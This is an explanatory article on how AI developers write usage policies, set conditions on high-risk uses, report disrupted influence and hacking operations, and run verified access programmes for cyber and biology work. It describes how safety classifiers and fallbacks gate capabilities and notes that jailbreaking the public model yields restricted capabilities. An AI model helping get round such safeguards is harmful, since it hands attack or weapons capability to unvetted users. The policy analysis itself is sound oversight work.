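# How AI developers label risky use and what malicious use they report

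## What usage policies are and what "elevated risk" means

A usage policy, which some companies call an acceptable use policy, is a developer's rules for what people may do with its AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had one since at least early 2021, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also has one. Both companies monitor their services and close accounts for violations. Since 2024, they and a few other firms have also published descriptions of some of the hackers, propagandists and fraudsters they removed.

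The terms "high risk" and "elevated risk" appear throughout this work, but they do not always mean the same thing. A bank that uses a chatbot to screen loan applicants, a security engineer who asks one to find vulnerabilities in a server, and an account used to generate fake comments for a foreign government all count as risky, but for different reasons, and developers respond to them differently.

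### Who has to follow the rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* defines a user as anyone who submits inputs to the company's products or services. This includes people typing into the Claude app, businesses whose software sends requests to the model through its programming interface (API), companies that get Claude through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller, and the customers of all those businesses. If a travel agency builds a booking assistant on Claude, a tourist who chats with it has to follow Anthropic's rules. The tourist may never learn this, because the agency must disclose that the assistant is an AI but does not have to name the model behind it. If the agency deploys an agent, a system that takes actions through a browser or other tools, the agency is responsible for what the agent does.

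Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a third-party summary by ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. OpenAI has applied one set of rules to all its products since October 2025, and it now requires prior approval for any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models.

OpenAI's changelog goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. It then vetted applications in advance. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and on 9 November 2022, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register applications. It promised instead to monitor for violations using a mix of automated and manual methods. Most of what developers now do about misuse follows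 from that choice to give people access first and look for misuse afterwards.

### How a policy differs from a refusal and from the law

A usage policy covers a person's conduct, and a person can break it even when the model cooperates fully. A model's refusal stops only one answer in one conversation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that asked for insults aimed at the Chinese dissident Li Ying. The model refused to write the insults, but it produced short comments and images that blamed data centres for Americans' rising electricity costs. The operators posted these on X through what looked like fake accounts, and OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts. A refusal alone may not slow such people much. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024)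 notes that some operators published the model's refusal messages on their own websites and social media.

A user can also run into a block without having done anything wrong. Some blocks come from classifiers, which are automated models that judge whether a message or a pattern of use falls into a prohibited category, and these models can make mistakes. Anthropic tells users that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Google likewise lists classifiers, protections inside the model and the disabling of malicious accounts as separate measures for its Gemini models.

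The policies also go well beyond the law. Anthropic prohibits erotic chats, and OpenAI prohibits political campaigning and real-money gambling, all of which are legal in many places. Anthropic treats everyone under 18 as a minor, whatever the local age of majority. It may warn users who break its rules, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access, while OpenAI lets users appeal its penalties. OpenAI grants approved partners case-by-case exceptions to its rules, and Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with certain government customers.

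OpenAI describes its rules as "no substitute for legal requirements", and Anthropic tells users with high-risk applications to follow local law wherever it conflicts with the policy or requires more. Breaking the law also breaches Anthropic's policy, so someone can lose their account over an illegal scheme even if they are never prosecuted.

### Risky uses, risky capabilities, risky accounts

Suppose the bank asks Claude to recommend whether to approve a mortgage. If the recommendation is wrong, the applicant could lose a home, even though lending is an ordinary business and nobody suspects the bank of malice. Anthropic uses the phrase "elevated risk of harm to individuals" for cases like this and calls them high-risk use cases. It permits them, but they must meet extra conditions because of that risk. A clinic's use of Claude to recommend a change in a patient's dose is also a high-risk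 use case.

Anthropic sets conditions on uses that carry elevated risk. When a bank uses AI to make a recommendation about an applicant, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before the bank acts on it, and the bank must tell the applicant that AI was involved. A chatbot that only explains how mortgages work needs no such review, but like any consumer-facing chatbot, it must tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Anthropic introduced this category in an earlier revision, announced in *Updating our Usage Policy*, which gave healthcare decisions and legal guidance as examples. OpenAI achieves much the same result by prohibiting customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as credit, housing and medicine without human review.

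The security engineer raises a different problem, because a thief would make the same request. Suppose she works for an online shop and, with the shop's permission, asks a model to find a flaw in its payment server and show how an intruder could exploit it, so that the shop will be safer. Work like this is called dual-use because it can help both defenders and attackers. Biology has dual-use work too, since a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker may both want to know how a pathogen escapes treatment. In both fields the risk comes from the capability, and the text of the request may not show who is asking.

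Anthropic permits security research on systems that the user owns or is authorised to test, but its real-time safeguards may still block this work. Security engineers can apply for access with adjusted safeguards through the company's Cyber Verification Program, and biologists can apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program. These are verified access programmes, which loosen safeguards for users who prove who they are and why they need the access.

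With the fake commenters, the risk lies in the account as a whole. Any teacher or local campaigner might innocently request a comic strip about electricity prices, but OpenAI described other signs that gave these accounts away. The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. They hid their location, since OpenAI does not offer its service in China. They also had ChatGPT polish internal work reports that discussed how to build believable personas and keep backup accounts in case a social media platform detected them.

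Conditions or an identity check would make little sense here. Instead, the developer investigates and, if the findings support the suspicion, bans the account. Security professionals then call the people behind it a threat actor, meaning a person or group that a developer or security team judges to be acting maliciously. That judgement is sometimes partial. OpenAI wrote that a second group of accounts in the same case was "likely" supporting activity in line with the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but it could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that the company concentrates on patterns in how threat actors behave, so that it can catch them without disrupting everyday users.

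The same activity can fall into different categories. The engineer is allowed to run her test on her employer's server, though a classifier may still block it until she completes verification. Running it against a stranger's server would break the rules, and a group doing so in shifts from a dozen linked accounts would warrant an investigation. Confusing the categories can easily lead to wrong conclusions. For example, a count of blocked cybersecurity requests is a poor estimate of the number of attackers because it includes an unknown number of people doing their jobs.

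### From a rule to a published case

Enforcement starts with a written rule, followed by detection, review and a sanction. Developers also refer a few cases to the authorities or publish them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides its investigators' work into slightly different steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, share. "Attribute" means working out who is behind the activity, which Anthropic does only "where the evidence allows". "Strengthen" means using the findings to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards.

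Anthropic gets leads on misuse from its own tools and enforcement staff, and also from intelligence partners and public sources. Outsiders can help because operations leave traces in several places at once. An indicator of compromise is a technical trace, such as a domain, a file's fingerprint or an email address, that lets others recognise the same operation. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups already known to the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. Someone had registered at least one of the accounts with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files.

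A law enforcement referral is a developer's own decision to tell police about a user, unlike a government data request, in which an authority demands information and the company has to answer. Of the actions developers take against users, referral is the one least often described in detail. The exception is child sexual abuse material, which both companies commit in writing to reporting. Anthropic reports it to the relevant authorities, and OpenAI reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

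AI developers publish a small selection of misuse cases, deliberately chosen to be unusual. Anthropic warned in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. The published cases therefore show what kinds of misuse can happen but are a weak guide to how often they do.

### How public reporting began

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft published companion reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had closed accounts belonging to five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The leads came from Microsoft, which was tracking more than 300 threat actors at the time, according to its report *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). Microsoft collected activity from infrastructure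 it knew these actors used and passed what it found to OpenAI.

The groups' activities were fairly mundane. The Russian group, which Microsoft ties to military intelligence, read up on satellite communications and radar. The North Korean group looked for experts on North Korea and drafted material probably meant for phishing them. The Iranian group wrote phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. One of the Chinese groups used the model largely as a search engine. The model refused when the group asked for code that looked malicious, but the group still lost its accounts.

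OpenAI and Microsoft both concluded in 2024 that AI had not given these groups much. They were trying to measure what is usually called uplift, or how much more an actor can do with a model than without it. Anthropic now breaks uplift down into speed, scale and depth. OpenAI said GPT-4, its leading model at the time, gave attackers "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could already get from public tools without AI, and Microsoft had seen no particularly novel attack techniques. Those findings cover the models of that year. Google has since reported its first case of a threat actor with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. Such an exploit attacks a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about.

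The two companies also promised to keep the public informed, OpenAI "when warranted" and Microsoft "as appropriate", which let them choose which cases to disclose. OpenAI's next report, in May 2024, covered five covert influence operations, campaigns that try to sway opinion while hiding who runs them. Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, call OpenAI the first AI research lab to publish reports on its disruptions. Other tech companies had already published similar reports, and in May 2024 OpenAI said it was publishing its findings "as other tech companies do" and credited years of threat reporting by the platforms where such content circulates. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled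 "false front" operations*, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that worked through sham journalists and a think tank.

Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and a much longer one in September 2026, with cases ranging from hacking and surveillance to biological misuse. Google published an analysis of AI misuse in January 2025 and updated it that November in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). It published a further edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), on 16 November 2026. In March 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published work on how attackers use AI.

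These companies have access to different evidence of misuse. Google's tracker covers misuse of other firms' tools as well as Gemini, and Microsoft can watch attackers' infrastructure directly. OpenAI has acknowledged that it does not always know where the content its models produce ends up. This gap matters more when threat actors use different AI models at different points in one operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says they may, because each developer then sees only the part that passed through its own service.

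## How the written rules sort uses into banned, conditional and ordinary

Anthropic's usage policy has three parts. The Universal Usage Standards list what nobody may do. The High-risk Use Case Requirements allow certain sensitive uses on conditions, and the Additional Use Case Guidelines cover a few kinds of product, such as consumer chatbots and services for children. Anything else is ordinary use, which needs no special precautions as long as it is legal.

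The current version of Anthropic's Usage Policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to its policy page. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) had set out the changes five weeks earlier. This is the fifth version since September 2023, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026).

### What Anthropic bans

The prohibitions come under 15 headings, including weapons, hacking, attacks on critical infrastructure, fraud, disinformation, sexual content and abuse of Anthropic's own platform. Some apply whatever the user's reasons. The weapons ban, for instance, has no exception for licensed manufacturers. It covers conventional, biological and chemical weapons, software for aiming or firing a weapon, and mounting weapons on drones. Anthropic bans particular uses rather than whole industries, so an arms maker could still use Claude to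 run its payroll.

Many other bans depend on permission. A user may look for weaknesses in a computer network only with the owner's authorisation, and may track a person only with that person's consent. The tracking ban covers "analysis of previously collected data" as well as live monitoring. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that, for software developers, this includes searching old logs or chat histories to follow one person. Cornelißen advises companies that analyse individual employees' messages to have consent or another legal basis, but the policy mentions only consent. A bank may screen accounts for money laundering if the account holders have agreed, and anyone may analyse aggregated data.

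Anthropic's policy has a separate heading for deception for the first time. Anthropic says the policy already prohibited fake accounts and fabricated news sites, but in rules spread across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. It combined these rules after finding state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude for this kind of deception. The new heading covers both commercial and political deception, so the same rule applies to a hotel that posts fake reviews and a government that creates a fake newspaper. It also covers planting misleading content in sources that search engines and AI systems use for answers.

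Anthropic has moved political campaigning from the banned category to the conditional one. Its June 2024 policy banned lobbying and the promotion of any candidate, party or issue. Users complained that this hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, and Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced the blanket ban with narrower ones on deception, disruption and the targeting of voters. Rijo points out that the 2026 version also dropped the general ban on personalised targeting. A campaign that could not have used Claude to write a leaflet in 2024 can now use it to tailor letters to individual voters, if it is honest about who is writing and respects the privacy rules.

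Anthropic also added a ban on "sustained and needless" abuse of its models. Headlines focused on this rule, but Cornelißen considers it the least important change for teams building products on Claude.

### High-risk recommendations

A recommendation is high-risk if it advises or decides about a specific individual in one of eleven areas, which Anthropic defines in some detail.

| Area | What counts |
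|---|---|
| Legal | Advising someone on their rights, liability or a specific legal matter; preparing documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosing a condition, including a mental health condition; interpreting symptoms or test results; recommending or changing a treatment or dose |
| Finance | Personal recommendations on specific investments; advice on someone's own taxes; preparing their tax return |
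| Credit | Approving or refusing a loan, or setting its amount or rate; producing a credit score for such decisions |
| Insurance | Underwriting or pricing a policy; deciding a claim; deciding what is covered; cancelling a policy |
| Housing | Approving, refusing or ranking rental or purchase applications; starting an eviction or foreclosure |
| Employment | Screening or ranking candidates; hiring, promotion, shifts and pay; evaluating, disciplining or dismissing workers |
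| Education and credentials | Admissions; grading exams that decide admission or licensing, unless they are multiple-choice; findings of academic misconduct |
| Healthcare access | Setting priority on a waiting list; deciding who is eligible for a treatment or when it ends |
| Public benefits and services | Deciding who gets benefits or essential services, and how much |
| Legal status and adjudication | Deciding civil, administrative or arbitration cases; immigration, asylum and citizenship |

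The two conditions on the bank's mortgage recommendation, qualified review and disclosure, apply in all eleven areas. The reviewer needs enough training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The review must be meaningful and happen before anyone receives the advice or acts on the decision. The reviewer remains responsible for the result, so a doctor who passes on a wrong dose is responsible for it even if the model produced it.

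Exclusions narrow these requirements a good deal. The requirements do not apply when Claude explains how a treatment works, what a law says or what a doctor's existing diagnosis means. They also do not apply to general wellness advice, internal research and drafting, or a fixed formula that leaves the model no judgement to make about the person. An accountant can have Claude summarise a client's receipts for the accountant's own use, but must review a tax return that Claude prepares for the client to sign.

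The exclusion for internal work may be the hardest to apply. An official deciding an asylum claim might read Claude's summary of a long file instead of the file itself. The summary contains no recommendation, so it probably falls outside the requirements, but if it leaves out one threat against the applicant, the omission could decide the claim.

It is also unclear whether the rule applies to someone who asks Claude about their own rash. The requirements seem written for people who use Claude to advise others, but the exclusions do not mention people seeking advice for themselves.

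### Machines that can hurt people

The 2026 revision added conditions for hardware that acts on Claude's outputs without human approval. They apply to six kinds of physical action:

- moving a vehicle, drone or robot through space that people may share
- applying enough force to injure someone, as a press or a lift can
- controlling dangerous energy or materials, such as high voltage or toxic chemicals
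- acting on the human body, for example by giving a drug or moving a surgical instrument
- controlling safety systems such as fire suppression, alarms and emergency shutoffs
- running industrial processes in which a fault could injure workers or the public

If a warehouse connects Claude to a robot arm, a qualified person must be able to watch the arm and stop it at any time. The arm must stop or hold a safe position if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Any limit on its speed or reach must be built into the arm or a separate controller, so the limit still holds if the model makes a mistake or someone manipulates it through prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads).

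Anthropic excludes household devices that stay within the manufacturer's limits and can at worst cause discomfort. It also excludes machine code that a qualified person checks before it runs, equipment that only monitors, and laboratory automation that handles harmless materials inside enclosed instruments.

The policy is less clear about utilities. Its section on critical infrastructure bans sabotage and unauthorised access, and a water company running its own pumps would be doing neither. But a reminder next to the rules on machines describes "actions related to" critical infrastructure as prohibited, so a cautious water company would probably ask Anthropic before connecting Claude to its systems.

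### How the conditions changed

Anthropic created the high-risk category in June 2024 because, it said, some decisions may have significant consequences for individuals and "require specialized expertise". The requirements applied to what the policy called integrations in seven areas, and they covered both advice to the public and decisions about individuals. In journalism, one of the seven areas, a publisher that generated articles automatically had to disclose the use of AI and have a professional review the articles.

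In August 2025 Anthropic announced a revision, effective that September, that applied the requirements only to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. Anthropic said it made the change because more companies were using Claude internally and with each other. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* attributed that year's changes to users who found the old rules too broad, but in Anthropic's post that complaint was about political content.

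The 2025 wording left it unclear whether hiring software counts as consumer-facing. A vendor sells the software to an employer and the employer reads the ranking, so the applicant may never see anything the model wrote, despite being the person with something to lose.

The current version explicitly applies the requirements to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. Anthropic presents this part of the update as a clarification for areas such as health and finance, and Cornelißen reports the company as saying that the duties themselves have not changed. Anthropic may always have understood them this way, but it is a real change for an employer who had read the 2025 wording as an exemption. Anthropic has also removed journalism from the list, which fits the new focus on individuals, since most automatically generated articles do not involve a decision about a particular reader.

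### Three cases

Suppose a letting agent asks Claude to rank 40 applications for one flat. Anthropic treats the ranking as a high-risk use, even if the agent makes the final choice. Someone who knows the business must review the ranking and be free to change it before the agent acts on it, and the agent must tell the applicants that AI was involved. These requirements don't apply if the software only checks a fixed rule, such as whether each applicant earns three times the rent. Anthropic bans using the software to rate applicants' trustworthiness from their social media posts without their knowledge or consent, even if a letting agent reviews the ratings.

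The software company and the letting agent are both users under the policy. The policy does not divide the duties between them, so they would be wise to agree in their contract who reviews the rankings and who informs the applicants.

Anthropic treats deciding an insurance claim as high-risk, but where the law permits, it waives human review for a few decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the individual. These are paying an insurance claim, approving cover for care that a clinician has ordered, granting access to a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. If a driver claims $2,000 for a damaged door, Claude can approve the full amount and the insurer can pay it immediately. If Claude proposes $1,500, a qualified person has to review the claim first, because a reduced payment is not wholly favorable.

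This makes sense for rules meant to protect the individual, because a mistaken refusal hurts the driver, while the insurer bears the loss from a mistaken payment. The waiver covers only the review and does not mention the policy's disclosure requirement, so the insurer should probably still tell the driver that AI was involved.

Detectives might give Claude the file on a series of burglaries and ask which of four suspects to arrest. Anthropic bans this even if an experienced officer reviews the answer, because its prohibition covers suggesting such decisions as well as making them. The ban also covers decisions to investigate, charge, prosecute, sentence or release someone early. The detectives could still use Claude for legal research, such as finding out what a court requires before it issues a warrant.

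In June 2024, Anthropic generally banned official law enforcement use but listed exceptions, including accounting, document summaries and data analysis to find missing people. It removed the list in 2025, saying that the exceptions had caused confusion and that the new wording did not change what was allowed. The current text no longer mentions missing people, and it bans tracking people without their consent, which a missing person cannot give. A police force looking for a missing child would therefore have reason to ask Anthropic to confirm in writing whether this use is allowed.

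### Where OpenAI draws the lines differently

OpenAI's policy is shorter and leaves more to interpretation. Its ban on automating high-stakes actions without human review takes the place of a separate high-risk category. The areas this ban covers overlap heavily with Anthropic's, though OpenAI also names critical infrastructure, national security and product safety components.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
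|---|---|---|
| Developing weapons | Banned | Banned |
| Political campaigning and lobbying | Allowed if honest and not disruptive | Banned |
| Real-money gambling | Left to the law | Banned |
| Erotic content for adults | Banned | No general ban, but bans on sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content |
| Decisions on jobs, housing, credit and insurance | Allowed with a qualified reviewer and disclosure | Allowed with human review |
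| Tailored legal or medical advice to others | Allowed with a qualified reviewer and disclosure | Allowed with a licensed professional involved |
| Paying an insurance claim in full | No reviewer needed where the law permits | No stated exemption from human review |
| Suggesting whom the police should arrest | Banned, even with a reviewer | Needs OpenAI's approval and human judgement |

OpenAI has also rewritten its conditions. Its October 2025 version referred to high-stakes "decisions", while the current one refers to "actions", which covers transactions, submissions and other steps as well as decisions. The new word suits AI agents better, since an agent might submit someone's visa application without deciding anything about them.

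OpenAI's rule on professional advice has become narrower. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's guide to the 2025 version, quotes a ban on providing tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is involved. The firm saw it as similar to the changes Anthropic had announced that August. OpenAI's ban now applies to people who build or offer AI tools that advise others, so it doesn't cover someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash. Anthropic's text is unclear on whether its rule covers such personal use.

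OpenAI's usage policy would be easier for the letting agent to follow in one respect, because it requires human review but does not require the agent to tell applicants about the AI, although the law might. The policy would be harder for the insurer, because it makes no exception for favorable decisions. Read literally, it would require a person to review even a decision to approve a claim, since that affects the driver's finances.

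### Exceptions for governments

Both companies can set different terms for governments. Since June 2024, an unchanged clause in Anthropic's policy has allowed contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities", if Anthropic judges that the contract and its safeguards adequately address the potential harms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the public policy exactly what a particular agency may do.

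OpenAI must review and approve any use of its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement before that use begins. Its principles for national security partnerships rule out mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade legal oversight, and high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement. An automated finding that someone meets the legal standard for arrest would break the last rule. A tool that helps a detective choose among suspects might not, provided that the detective really makes the decision. Anthropic's standard policy would prohibit that tool even if the detective made the decision.

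The principles also allow some military uses. OpenAI does not categorically exclude offensive operations or help with targeting, and it does not require a human to approve every action a system takes. But people must set the conditions in advance, including the type of target, the area and how long the system may operate. OpenAI compares its method to common law, with each approved or rejected use becoming a precedent for the next. It promises to share those precedents within the company, so the public may see only the resulting changes to the principles.

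On 27 February 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, after the company refused to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). ConductAtlas reports that the designation could bring restrictions or closer scrutiny for federal contracting officers.

There are serious arguments for and against letting a software supplier decide which lawful operations an army may carry out. A government answers to voters and courts, and a supplier does not, so it is odd for the supplier to make that decision. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in its principles, writing that such questions should not fall to "a small group of private actors". But the law may not have caught up with what AI makes possible, and a supplier that waits for it could help build something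 that lawmakers would have banned if they had thought of it. OpenAI also concedes that legal and oversight frameworks may in some cases have to change before a government deploys the technology.

Anthropic kept the restrictions in its general rules afterwards. The policy that took effect in November still bans operating weapons and tracking people without their consent, and still allows separate terms for governments.

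OpenAI has its own agreement with the department, now also called the Department of War. Its statement on the agreement lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language it quotes permits "all lawful purposes" and is narrower than the red line on weapons, barring the system from independently directing them only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the department changed its policy, that clause could allow more, although OpenAI says it also relies on safeguards beyond the written terms. In a later reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) cited both policy restrictions and safeguards in the model itself as protection against serious harm.

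### Does anyone check?

The conditions on high-risk uses protect people only if customers follow them, and Anthropic can't easily tell whether they do. It can see what the letting agent sends to Claude and what comes back, but this doesn't show whether anyone read the ranking before the agent rejected 39 people, or whether those people learned that AI was involved. The usage policy does not require customers to register a high-risk use, keep records of their reviews or accept an audit. OpenAI ended general registration of applications in 2022 and has since brought back advance approval for only a few kinds of customer.

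Appointing a human reviewer may not achieve much. OpenAI warns in its national security principles that reviewers may defer to the system, lack the time to assess its output or be unable to understand it. It therefore says it will consider whether people can exercise real judgement, as well as whether a human is nominally involved. A letting agent who approves every ranking in ten seconds is not exercising real judgement either. Anthropic requires a "meaningful" review but sets no minimum time or method.

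Bans are easier to monitor than conditions, because the request itself often reveals the violation. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, among 250,000 conversations from a single week, about 0.002% included requests that broke the election rules, or roughly five conversations if that share applies to the whole sample. Anthropic can therefore search its traffic for a prohibited kind of request, though the figure doesn't show what happened to the people who made those requests. A similar search for loan decisions could find the recommendations but couldn't show whether a person had reviewed them.

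Anthropic's new policy allows penalties if the company suspects a violation, whereas its 2025 policy allowed them if it learned of one, as Rijo notes. Rijo also lists warnings and limits on access as additions to the penalties, although Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had already provided for warnings. The lower threshold could help with high-risk uses, where Anthropic may see only a suspicious pattern, such as thousands of tenant rankings arriving overnight. It also makes it easier to penalise a customer whose qualified reviewer checks those rankings the next morning.

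Some of the pressure to comply comes from other companies. Cornelißen observes that once a rule is explicit, a customer or a firm's own lawyers can hold the firm to it. A housing association buying ranking software can ask who reviews the results and refuse to sign if the vendor has no good answer. The association can see people and records that Anthropic cannot, though it may have little reason to look closely if the software saves it money.

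## Verified access to capabilities that both attackers and defenders want

Anthropic's usage policy allows security testing with the system owner's permission, but Claude can't check whether a user has it. A thief could paste a forged contract into the chat and ask for the same code an honest tester would. The policy gives Anthropic grounds to ban the thief later, but it does little to help Claude decide whether to answer.

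Biology also has capabilities that both attackers and defenders want. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A person who wanted a poison could describe the work in similar terms, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

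A developer could refuse such requests from everyone, but that would leave defenders with worse tools. Anthropic and OpenAI block much of this work by default and make exceptions through their verified access programmes. Verification favours applicants with a name, an employer and a public record, who have more to lose if they misuse a model and are easier to find afterwards, but it doesn't reveal their intent.

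### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic offers its strongest model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Mythos has looser safeguards for cybersecurity or biology and is available only to vetted users.

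The split began in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Before that, Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that protect important software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a wider release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in one test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

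When one of Fable's safety classifiers flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable Opus model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists three kinds of security work that trigger a fallback: penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, and searching compiled programs for flaws. The Opus model may not help either, because the generally available Opus and Sonnet models have their own safeguards, which block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

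These safeguards somewhat reduce performance for ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research, the scores of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differed by less than one percentage point.

Both names refer to the same model, so anyone who bypasses Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) gets some of the capabilities that Anthropic reserves for verified users.

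### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme for security professionals had one level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the tiers as follows.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
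| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with cyber safeguards that vary by tier. The biology safeguards don't change, so a penetration tester can't use Mythos to design a toxin. The usage policy still applies, and no tier allows denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), extortion, mass destruction of data or physical damage. Anthropic also prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier, although few attackers are likely to state their intent.

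People who only want Claude to review their code or patch known flaws don't need the programme. Individual applicants can be independent researchers, maintainers of open-source software or bug bounty hunters, who report flaws to companies for a reward. To verify their identity, they need an original passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number, and must attest that they have certain security controls.

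The higher tiers require more evidence. A company with its own red team, employees who act as attackers, must prove that it has a security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For Specialized Access, an organisation must also explain what it can't do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic and the US government review the application together.

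Anthropic continues to monitor users after approving them. Participants must let Anthropic retain their data unless they already have an exemption. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. By default, people may also review conversations that Anthropic's automated systems flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

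### From a blocked request to a client's network

Suppose a supermarket chain hires a security firm to test its network. A tester finds an outdated login server and asks Fable to write an exploit for it, to show the chain how far an intruder could get. The request triggers the classifier. The usage policy allows the work because the firm has the chain's written permission, but the firm needs Red Team Access to get much help from Claude.

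If the firm has been using Claude's Team plan, it has to switch to an API or Enterprise account, because Team customers qualify only for Defense Access. Then it must show that it is a real testing firm. One strong credential can be enough, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm with no such credential needs all of these:

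- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted work agreement, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The firm also has to attest that it runs background checks, controls its employees' devices, restricts outgoing network traffic and uses logins that resist phishing. While the firm waits for a decision, Anthropic can give it Defense Access if it qualifies. The testers could then use Claude to confirm flaws in the firm's own systems, but not in the supermarket's login server.

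By default, even Red Team Access covers only the firm's own systems and its independent bug bounty research, not the supermarket's network. To work for clients, the firm has to register its testing as a managed service, explain who operates the model and what clients receive, and have a company officer sign off. The supermarket can have a finished report that the firm's staff have reviewed, but it must never prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week. If the firm works for clients without approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

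Finally, an administrator assigns the testers to a separate workspace and turns on access there. Claude may still block some legitimate requests. In a September e-mail, Anthropic (2026) told one approved customer to check that it was using the right account and then use a form to report any block it thought was a mistake, so that staff could review it. The e-mail added that ransomware development would stay blocked regardless of the customer's status.

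If both reviews meet their targets, the firm waits about three weeks, which could be longer than the test. It should face less delay with its next client, since Anthropic approves a service and not each job. It should probably also tell the supermarket that Anthropic will retain the firm's prompts, which may describe unfixed security holes in the network.

### Biologists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it narrowed its biology classifier so that people could ask about their lab results or study for an exam, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that researchers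 in biology and chemistry would remain limited to Opus models for now.

The Life Sciences Verification Program is meant to fill that gap. Anthropic developed it with the US government, enrolled the first participants in the summer, and now takes applications from life scientists for Mythos 5.2. Participants get safeguards designed for professional research and development, but safeguards in other fields, including cybersecurity, still apply to them.

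OpenAI has a similar scheme for its mainline models. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites applications from organisations, which must verify the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI may ask for more documents before approval or at any time after.

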